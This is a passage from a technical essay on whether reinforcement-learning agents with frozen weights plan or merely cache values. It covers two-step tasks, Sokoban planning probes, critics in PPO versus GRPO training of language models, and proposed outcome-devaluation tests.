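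Suppose an agent has no information yet about which state is better. It chooses left, a rare transition takes it to state 2, and it gets a reward. An agent that caches a value for each first choice raises its value for left because a reward followed. A planner instead raises its value for state 2 and switches to right, which usually leads there.

With starting values of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.2, the caching agent now values left at 0.6 and right at 0.5. After allowing for a possible swap, the planner assigns a probability of 0.88 to state 2 being the better state, so it values right at 0.68 and left at 0.32. The table gives each agent's probability of choosing left again under a softmax with $\beta = 3$.

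| What followed the choice of left | Caching agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 (common), reward | 57% | 75% |
| State 2 (rare), reward | 57% | 25% |
| State 1 (common), no reward | 43% | 25% |
| State 2 (rare), no reward | 43% | 75% |

The caching agent responds only to the reward, while the planner's response to a reward depends on where it arrived.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained eight networks on this task for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, then froze the weights and tested the networks on 300 more episodes. The frozen networks' choices showed the planner's pattern, although the algorithm that trained them did no planning. The researchers also computed prediction errors from one network's value output and compared them with those of two reference algorithms, the planner and a caching algorithm. The planner's errors accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the network's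 errors. The part of the caching algorithm's errors that was unrelated to the planner's accounted for practically none.

### Removing the value output or the reward input

Those prediction errors come from the part of the agent that developers would discard, but the agent's choices do not depend on that part. In the network that played the two-step task, the same 48 units feed the action preferences and the value estimate through separate output weights, and the network does not receive the value estimate as an input. Deleting the value output would therefore leave the activity of all 48 units and every action probability unchanged. Any information about value in those units would also remain. In a related task, Wang and Kurth-Nelson found units whose activity tracked the last action, the last reward and the current value of a choice.

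When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input in the bandit tasks and kept the other inputs, performance fell to chance. In the two-step task, a frozen network that had learned the planner's rule would treat a constant reward input of 0 as a run of unrewarded trials. It would keep turning away from the state it had just visited, regardless of which state was yielding reward. In its own account of the research, DeepMind (2018) wrote that reward conveys information about the task as well as adjusting weights.

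Some agents still need their critic after training, however. For one simulation, Wang and Kurth-Nelson built separate recurrent networks for the actor and the critic, and gave the actor the prediction error instead of the reward. The critic's estimate therefore affected the actor's input at every step, even with frozen weights. The agent chose between a safe arm that always gave a reward of 1 and a risky arm that sometimes gave a reward of 4. When 4 was subtracted from the prediction error after each risky reward, the agent chose the risky arm less often, much as rats had when their dopamine was blocked. If developers replaced this critic's output with the raw reward, the actor's inputs would differ from those it had trained on, and its choices could change. Developers therefore need to check whether a critic's output feeds into the actor before they discard the critic.

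### Has the network only cached a larger policy?

An agent can produce the two-step pattern without planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated an agent that uses the last trial as a cue. It chooses left after a reward in state 1 or no reward in state 2, and right after a reward in state 2 or no reward in state 1. These four fixed responses match the direction of the planner's preference in every row of the table, although the agent never works out where an action will lead.

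This agent considers only the most recent trial, so an experimenter can tell it from a planner by checking whether earlier trials affect its choices. Akam and colleagues' second agent is harder to distinguish. It combines evidence from many trials into a belief about which state currently gives more reward, then makes one fixed response if state 1 is better and another if state 2 is. In a simplified version of the task, it was rewarded about as often as a planner, which got a reward on 65 per cent of trials, while a caching agent got one on 59 per cent. Fitting models to the choices could distinguish it from the planner, but the simulations had 100,000 trials per agent, far more than most experiments.

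Akam and colleagues compare this strategy to a habit that responds to an inferred state of the world instead of a visible cue. For example, a commuter may have worked out long ago which route is best in rush hour and which at other times, and now only needs to judge whether it is rush hour.

The objection applies to the frozen networks because left usually led to state 1 in every training episode. Once a network had inferred which state was better, the same first choice was always best for that state. The close match with the planner's prediction errors doesn't answer the objection, because Wang and Kurth-Nelson's reference planner also tracked a belief about which state was better. An agent with that belief and a fixed response for each state could produce the same errors. Li (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, also describes it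 as unclear which algorithm emerges from this kind of training.

The network cannot have stored a separate response for every possible history. Each trial can go eight ways (two choices, two states, and a reward or none), so 100 trials have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible histories, and training covered only a million trials. The network must compress its history somehow, but a belief about a single hidden fact would be enough.

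Success with new stimuli doesn't rule this out either. In another of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's simulations, the agent saw two unfamiliar pictures and had six trials to learn which one was rewarded. After training, the 14 successful networks, out of 50 trained, chose correctly from the second trial onwards, even with pictures that had never appeared in training. They cannot have stored a preference for each picture, but they could all have used one stored rule of staying with a picture that is rewarded and leaving one that isn't.

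Akam and colleagues suggest making the usual transitions reverse from time to time, so that left sometimes leads mostly to state 2. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task of this kind. A reward in state 1 then no longer indicates which action to take next, unless the agent also keeps track of where each action leads. For a network with extensive training, though, this only increases the number of situations from two to four:

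| Better state | Left usually leads to | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Left |
| 1 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 2 | Left |

A network could learn a response to each row, so developers could make the test stricter by leaving one row out of training. A network that combined its two beliefs could still work out the answer for that row, but one that had learned only the other three responses would have none for it.

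### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Researchers can also look for planning inside a network instead of inferring it from the network's choices. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent that had learned to play Sokoban without a world model, a component built to predict the effects of actions. Sokoban is a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent's memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, and it performs three rounds of computation before every move.

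Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the activity at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes' predictions of its later actions became more accurate, as expected if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

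To test whether these plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each of its possible readings, such as "left" or "never". The researchers added the vector for "never" to the activity $g$ at squares along the short route:

$$g \leftarrow g + w_{\text{never}}.$$

At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that led along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with the rates for random vectors of similar size in brackets.

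| Layer of the network | Changing the agent's route | Changing a box's route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random vectors' results varied widely, and the vector at the start of the long route may have directly prompted the first move. But that vector was applied only until the agent made the move, and the agent still had to finish the level by the new route.

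Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar agent plans. They found that individual channels of its memory represent pushing a box, or moving the agent, in a particular direction. Changing the box channels made the agent take an alternative action chosen by the researchers in 86.3 per cent of cases, and changing the agent channels did so in 53.2 per cent. The second figure is lower partly because the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Erasing what 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

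The weights between these channels shift activity by one square in the direction of a move, which amounts to part of a transition model. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At a wall, the activity becomes negative and spreads back along the path, which removes the dead end and lets another route replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a forty-by-forty level, though it had trained only on ten-by-ten boards. This would be hard to explain if the agent had stored a separate response for each kind of board.

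This network evaluates routes separately from its value output. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activity in its path channels to action values, because this activity determines which of the competing moves the agent makes, and because targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But the activity doesn't reflect the training penalty of 0.1 per step. The agent tends to take shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer of two paths. They think the value output probably just counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the critic depends on the plan, and deleting the critic would leave the plan intact.

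None of these experiments removed the reward for a target. The Sokoban agent plans a new route on each board, but its fixed weights start a path at anything that looks like a target. If pushing a box onto one target stopped earning a reward, and nothing on the screen showed this, the agent would still plan a route to it, because the target's value is cached in the weights.

### A devaluation that would answer the objection

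Every frozen agent with memory has a policy over histories, even if it plans. If "a larger cached policy" means only this, no experiment could count against the objection. The objection is testable if the phrase means that training taught the agent which action to take in each kind of situation, so it doesn't need to consider the action's outcome.

A suitable test has to give the agent a new link between an action and an outcome, and then change the outcome's worth separately. The three phases that Carvalho and colleagues describe for revaluation experiments (learning, relearning and test) can all take place within one episode, with the weights frozen throughout:

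1. The agent presses several levers and sees which food each one delivers. The pairing changes between episodes, so the weights cannot store it.
2. The developers take the levers away and give the agent one of the foods directly, with a reward input of 0 instead of the usual 1.
3. They return the levers, and the agent chooses.

The agent needs to observe which food it gets as well as the reward, because a network that received only the reward could not connect the worthless food with its lever. Only the first choice in the last phase should count, because each reward input of 0 changes the agent's activity, so it would keep learning even with the food withheld. Freezing the weights prevents such learning in an agent without memory.

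Developers can save the network's activity after the first phase and run the rest of the episode from that state several times, devaluing a different food each time. As with the copies of the two-lever agent, every run starts from the same point. If the agent avoids whichever lever delivers the devalued food, its earlier experience with the levers cannot explain the difference between runs.

With two levers and two foods, there are only four combinations of pairing and devalued food, so a network might learn a response to each. Five levers and five foods allow 120 pairings and 600 combinations. The developers could train on some of these and test on the rest. They could also test a level of worth that never occurred in training, for the same reason as with the two-lever agent. *On the Reliability and Generalizability of Brain-inspired Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a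 task with part of this design, in which some trials reward only tokens of a stated colour. But if every colour had been the goal during training, an agent could do well with one stored response per colour.

Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because a network trained without any devaluations would have had no reason to learn to connect a food's new worth with its lever, even if it could plan in other ways. The training set therefore needs to include some devaluations but leave out enough combinations for the test.

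An agent that passed would be goal-directed in the sense that psychologists use for rats, even though it has no critic and its weights don't change. Developers could test whether its choice depends on the expected food by adding an intervention like those of Bush and colleagues. After devaluing food A, the developers would edit the network's memory so that lever A appeared to deliver food B and lever B food A. An agent that chooses by expected outcome should then return to lever A.

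## Language models trained with a value network and released without it

A released language model also acts with fixed weights. Its developers can tell it in a prompt that something it learned to produce is no longer wanted. Many such models were trained by reinforcement learning, some alongside a critic that their developers left out of the release.

### How PPO trains a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Training with PPO repeats five steps:

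1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. A grader gives each complete response a reward. The grader may be a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, or a program that awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. A value network, the critic, estimates at every token how much reward to expect.
4. The algorithm combines the reward and the estimates into an advantage for each token.
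5. The algorithm updates the policy with the same clipped objective that trained the CoinRun agents, and moves the critic's estimates towards the rewards that followed.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) explains that the critic often starts as a copy of the policy, with the layer that outputs token probabilities replaced by one that outputs a single number. Many developers also penalize departures from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

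The advantage in step 4 is a weighted sum of the prediction errors $\delta$ from that token onwards:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

$\lambda$, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much the algorithm relies on the critic. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the only reward $R$ comes at the end, the critic's estimates of later states cancel and the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, and its errors average out. If $\lambda$ is 0.95, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.006, so the critic's estimates of later states largely determine the advantage, and their errors can affect the actor's training.

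Most developers deploy only the policy after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't throw away your value model!* that developers often don't save the critic's weights, or save them but don't release them.

The critic and the reward model both take in text and output a number, but the reward model scores a finished response, while the critic estimates how a partial response will turn out if the current policy finishes it. A reward model might give half a proof a low score because it is incomplete, but if the policy completes such proofs correctly 80 per cent of the time, the half-proof has a value of 0.8.

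In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason at length about mathematics problems, following what was then the common practice of starting the critic from a reward model. The critic gave early tokens low values because the response was still incomplete, and its estimates rose as the response grew. Every added token therefore looked like an improvement, and the earliest tokens received the largest undeserved advantages. The policy began to write shorter responses and solved fewer problems. Yuan and colleagues then trained the critic on responses from a fixed policy before the main training and used $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's own targets, which raised the score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 5.6 to 49.0.

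### GRPO and the average of a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the group and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Suppose four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. If a correct response contains a mistake that the model later fixed, GRPO reinforces the mistake along with the rest, whereas an accurate critic could have given it a negative advantage. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes this way of computing the advantage as the only difference between GRPO and PPO.

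Rewards of 11, 10, 10 and 11 would give the same four advantages. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would give the correct response an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so a correct response gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rarer. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is 0.

The proof that a baseline cancels requires it to be independent of the action, but the group average includes the response's own reward. For a group of $n$, $r_i - \bar{r}$ equals $1 - 1/n$ times the difference between $r_i$ and the average reward of the other responses. In the example, which has four responses, the first earned 1 and the others averaged 1/3, and three quarters of that difference is 0.5. Including the response's own reward therefore shrinks the average update by a quarter without changing its direction. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ can change the direction because it gives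 some prompts more weight than others, and the variant Dr. GRPO omits this division.

A policy trained this way has no learned critic, so it could not have cached a critic's values. Each update still favours responses that earned more reward than others in a group sampled from the same prompt. The group's average reward is an estimate of the prompt's value under the current policy. Fox and Loewenstein would call this estimate volatile, because the algorithm discards it after the update.

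As with the two-lever agent, this training doesn't teach the policy the overall level of reward. A prompt the model always answers correctly has a value of 1, and a prompt it never answers correctly has a value of 0, but both produce advantages of 0.

### Which training recipes keep a critic

Developers drop the critic mainly to save computing resources. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a model trained with GRPO, notes that a critic is typically as large as the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues calculate that, for a model with seven billion weights, training the critic takes 112 gigabytes of extra memory. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

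Some published recipes still use a critic. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance recipe that builds on the repaired critic of Yuan and colleagues. It also lists Open-Reasoner-Zero as a recipe with a critic, and Wei and colleagues add a more recent one, SAO. The table gives AIME 2024 scores for models trained from the same 32-billion-weight base model.

| Recipe | Critic | Score |
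|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Yes | 5 |
| DeepSeek's recipe with GRPO | No | 47 |
| DAPO, a later recipe of the same kind | No | 50 |
| VAPO | Yes | 60 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | Yes | 11 |
| VAPO with the same $\lambda$ for actor and critic | Yes | 33 |

The last two rows show how much a recipe with a critic depends on training the critic well. VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for critics in general, because VAPO also includes other changes. Removing one of them, an extra term that imitates correct responses, lowers its score to 54.

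Wei and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving PPO and GRPO the same actor objective and the same number of responses per update. They ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. To explain the results, they use an approximation for how closely an update points along the true policy gradient:

$$\text{expected cosine similarity} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

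Here $B$ is the number of responses in a batch, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the similarity that remains when the noise has averaged out. A similarity of 1 means the same direction. A bootstrapped critic lowers the noise but also lowers $c$, because larger batches don't remove its errors. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 64 responses, PPO's similarity is 0.50 and GRPO's is 0.25. With 4,096 responses, PPO's is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.90. The two similarities are equal at 1,500 responses.

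The experiments broadly followed this pattern. In mathematics, PPO led with small batches but lost its lead at a batch size of 256 or 1,024, depending on how much it relied on the critic. In longer tasks, where the model operated a computer through text commands, PPO kept its lead until the largest batch tested, 2,048, though each of those models was trained only once. The critics in mathematics had an unusual advantage because they received the correct answer and a worked solution as input, which the actor did not. Such a critic's estimates contain information that the actor had no direct access to, so deleting the critic removes more than a second copy of what the actor learned.

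Someone who has only a released model's weights therefore needs its training report to find out whether the model was trained with a critic and how much the actor relied on it.

### How accurate these critics are

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the critic of a seven-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy finish it 256 times and calculated the share of correct answers. By the end of training, about 65 per cent of the critic's estimates were within 0.05 of this share. They also tested whether the critic rated the best of five possible next steps from the same point highest. For most of training, its accuracy was little better than the 20 per cent expected by chance.

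The critics in these experiments had looked well trained by the usual measure, since their estimates explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns. The two results are compatible because a critic can explain much of the variance by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, while choosing the next step requires distinguishing states that share a problem and almost all of their text.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found the same weakness in newer models. Their critics could distinguish responses likely to succeed from ones likely to fail. Within a response, though, the estimates stayed nearly flat even where the true value changed sharply. Part of their explanation is that the critic has the same target, the final reward $R$, at all $T$ tokens. If $v_t$ is the estimate at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ is the average estimate, the critic's error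 splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2.$$

The second part penalises any variation within the response. If a correct response has two tokens with estimates of 0.5 and 0.9, the error is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, while two estimates of 0.7 give an error of 0.09. This can't be the whole explanation, because a flexible enough critic with enough data would still learn the true values. Different responses that pass through the same state end in different rewards, and the estimate with the lowest error is the average of those rewards. Li and colleagues also point to the similarity of neighbouring states, which makes the updates for many tokens nearly identical. When they trained the critic on only three well-separated tokens per response, its error within responses fell by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at three points along the response,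 and the policy also improved.

Other papers attribute the problem to the critic's design. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that a network that reads a partial response once and outputs a number may be unable to represent the value function, because some value functions take many sequential steps to compute. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between what the critic represents and how the policy uses its earlier text. Both expect better critics to recover the benefits of learning values. A bad critic can be worse than none. In *LightningRL* (2026), adding a critic when training a language model that writes several tokens at once lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 90.3 to 80.7 per cent.

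If a critic can't distinguish a good next step from a bad one, an actor can't have cached that distinction from it. Whatever such an actor has learned about individual steps must have come mainly from the final rewards of many responses, as with GRPO. The actor could still have learned the critic's systematic errors, especially at low values of $\lambda$. One such error is the bias toward short responses that Yuan and colleagues found.

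Developers also lose less by removing a language model's critic than by removing a robot's or a rat's. They can return to any partial response by feeding its text back to the policy, whereas most physical environments can't be returned to an earlier state. If they still have the grader, they can estimate the partial response's value by having the frozen policy finish it many times and averaging the rewards. Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine continuations from each step in place of a critic during training, and their policies outperformed those trained with PPO. Developers can therefore recover the values from the policy and the grader together, although neither stores them.

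### Generating text with the critic still attached

Liu and colleagues kept the critic and used it when generating text. Before choosing each token, their method, PPO-MCTS, builds a tree of possible continuations. It repeatedly follows a promising branch, adds a new partial text, has the critic estimate that text's value, and uses the estimate to update the values of the tokens that led there. After 50 rounds, it favours the token it visited most often. The table compares this with sampling directly from the same policy.

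| Task | Policy alone | Policy, critic and search |
|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of negative text | 52% | 87% |
| Negative continuations of positive text | 65% | 91% |
| Average maximum toxicity (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Questions answered correctly with the help of generated facts | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Reward for chatbot responses | 1.72 | 1.75 |

The large gains in the first three rows suggest that the critic held information about value that the policy alone did not use. But the method also adds search, and Liu and colleagues ran several comparisons that help to separate the two. When the critic chose the best of 50 complete texts, the success rates were 51 and 66 per cent, practically the same as without a critic. Using the critic to choose each token without a search gave much lower success than the full method, and in the chatbot task it lowered the reward to 0.89.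 Replacing the critic with the reward model in the search also reduced success, as one would expect if the search needs estimates for unfinished texts. The gains therefore came from combining the critic with the search.

A policy trained for four times as many steps still satisfied the goal less often than the original policy with search, so ordinary training did not easily give the policy what it lacked. But some of the gap was intentional, because the penalty for departing from the reference policy stops the actor from maximising reward, even if it has learned which continuations would earn more. Researchers would have to look inside the actor or obtain values from its probabilities to find out whether the critic's information is missing from the actor or merely has too little effect on its choices.

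### What the policy's probabilities reveal about value

The identity from soft actor-critic offers a way to do the second. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply it to language models. If a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the reference policy, then $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a token is that token's advantage. Adding a token to a text always produces the same next state, so the advantages add up along a response. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the $t$-th token. If there is no reward before the end, then after $k$ tokens

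$$V(s_k) - V(s_0) = \beta\,(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_k),$$

where $s_0$ is the prompt alone and $s_k$ is the prompt plus those tokens.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and two partial responses to the same prompt have summed log-ratios of 3 and 1. The first then has a value 0.2 higher than the second. Both policies and $\beta$ are enough to rank all partial responses to a prompt by value, but not to calculate the value of the prompt itself. If the policies that Liu and colleagues trained had been optimal in this sense, their critic could not have ranked continuations better than these sums. Rerunning their search with the sums in place of the critic would directly test whether the policy contained the information behind the gains. If the gains remained, it did, and if they disappeared, only the critic did.

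Rafailov and colleagues provide some evidence that a policy can hold cached value. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of responses that people have compared, with no critic or separate reward model. In one example, they took a model trained to summarise online posts and edited a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation to include a wrong salary and a wrong type of job. The log-ratios identified the tokens with these errors, although the training data had only compared whole summaries. This was an illustration, not a systematic test. In a larger experiment, they searched for responses with high probability under the policy, keeping the five best partial texts at each step. This raised the summaries' win rate against human-preferred ones by 10 to 15 per cent, about as much as others had gained with a separate value function. Keeping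 more than five made the summaries much longer and eventually worse.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove in the same work that the token scores of any language model, before the softmax, are optimal action values for some reward function. This is true even of a model that was never trained with a reward, because the proof constructs a reward to fit the scores. The result is therefore not evidence that a model learned values, or that the reward it would be optimal for is the one its developers used. As with soft actor-critic, reading the log-ratios as values of the actual training reward requires knowing the strength of the penalty and that training came close to the optimum. Li and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their PPO experiments, so the formula gives no values for those policies.

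### A robot policy that reads an advantage label

A critic's estimates can also serve as an input to the actor. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot policy to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A separate value network learned to predict how many steps remained until the task was done, and estimated whether each recorded action had brought success closer by more than a threshold. The policy then learned to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the corresponding label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", as a text input. During deployment, the developers set the label to positive. The full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on diverse laundry and espresso.

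The robot doesn't need the value network after training, but its policy stores something different from what a PPO-trained policy stores. PPO makes poor actions less likely, while this policy learns to reproduce them when the label is negative. The only information about value in the label is which side of the threshold an action fell on.

Changing the label would not be a devaluation test, even though the label is an input about value that varied in training. It describes how well an action serves the task, and none of its settings means that the task's outcome has lost its value. If nobody wanted espresso any more, "Advantage: positive" would still elicit the movements that used to finish an espresso quickly.

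### Devaluing a rewarded feature in the prompt

Developers can tell a language model in its prompt that something it was rewarded for is no longer wanted. Suppose they use GRPO to train a model to answer questions, and the grader gives extra reward for a table and for a worked example. They then freeze the weights and add a sentence to the prompt saying that the reader no longer wants tables. In a second condition, the sentence says that the reader no longer wants worked examples, and in a third it is an irrelevant remark of the same length. They count how often tables and worked examples appear in the answers, and give the same prompts to the reference model from before the reinforcement learning.

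The trained model might keep writing tables for at least three reasons. It may have cached a preference for tables during the rewarded training. It may be repeating a pattern from pretraining, where it learned to predict the next token of existing text. Pretraining makes the tokens in that text more probable regardless of their worth, much like the habit rule of Miller and colleagues, except that the model repeats what human writers did rather than its own past actions. Or the model may fail to follow the instruction, like a planning agent whose record of the food's worth never changed.

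The reference model helps to tell these apart. Suppose it writes tables in 20 per cent of answers normally and in 5 per cent when told in the prompt that they are unwanted. The instruction then divides the odds of a table by 4.75. The trained model normally writes tables in 90 per cent of answers, odds of 9 to 1. If the instruction affects it equally strongly, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, and it writes tables in 65 per cent of answers.

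| Reference model | Trained model | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 5% | 90% → 5% | The trained preference applies only when tables are wanted |
| 20% → 5% | 90% → 65% | The instruction works as before, against a stronger stored preference |
| 20% → 5% | 90% → 90% | The trained model no longer follows this instruction |
| 20% → 20% | 90% → 90% | Neither model follows it, so the test says little about training |

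Without the reference model, a developer might mistake the 65 per cent in the second row for a failure to follow instructions. For the third row, the developers should ask the model which feature the reader doesn't want. A correct answer would show that the model had registered the reader's preference, just as a rat's refusal of the pellet shows that it no longer wants the pellet, but that this information had not affected the writing.

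Even the second row does not show that reward was necessary. To test this, the developers could train another copy of the reference model, without reward, to imitate answers with tables until it also writes tables 90 per cent of the time. If its rate also falls to 65 per cent after the instruction, the persistence reflects only how strong the preference is. If the rate falls much further, something about the rewarded training made the preference harder to override.

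This design has a weakness that the lever tasks do not. A table is both the model's action and the outcome for the reader, so a sentence about unwanted tables practically names the action to avoid. A model that has seen many instructions may have learned to leave out whatever a prompt calls unwanted. That would be a stored response to an input, like that of the agent trained both hungry and full.

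A stricter version of the test separates the action from its outcome. The model is an agent with two commands that have meaningless names. In training, one command fetches maps and the other fetches letters, and both kinds of document earn a reward. The test prompt says that maps are no longer wanted but mentions neither command. The developers count only the first command the model issues, before any document arrives. To avoid the map command, the model has to connect that command with maps, and maps with the statement that they are no longer wanted. As in the lever tests, the developers then repeat the test with letters unwanted instead.

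If training always paired the same command with maps, the weights can store that link. If the pairing varied, the model has to learn it from documents fetched earlier in the same conversation, as a recurrent agent with frozen weights would learn it through changes in its activity. Training should include some devaluations in either case, as with the recurrent agents, but never of the documents used in the test. *EVOKE*'s results with altered goals suggest that such training helps.

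The developers could run a saved critic on the same prompt, and a drop in its estimate after the map command would show that it had used the new information. The absence of a drop would be harder to interpret, because these critics are poor at distinguishing one next step from another. The developers could instead sample many continuations from the policy after each command and grade them by the new standard. That would give the true value of each command under the frozen policy, but it would not show whether any part of the network had estimated that value.
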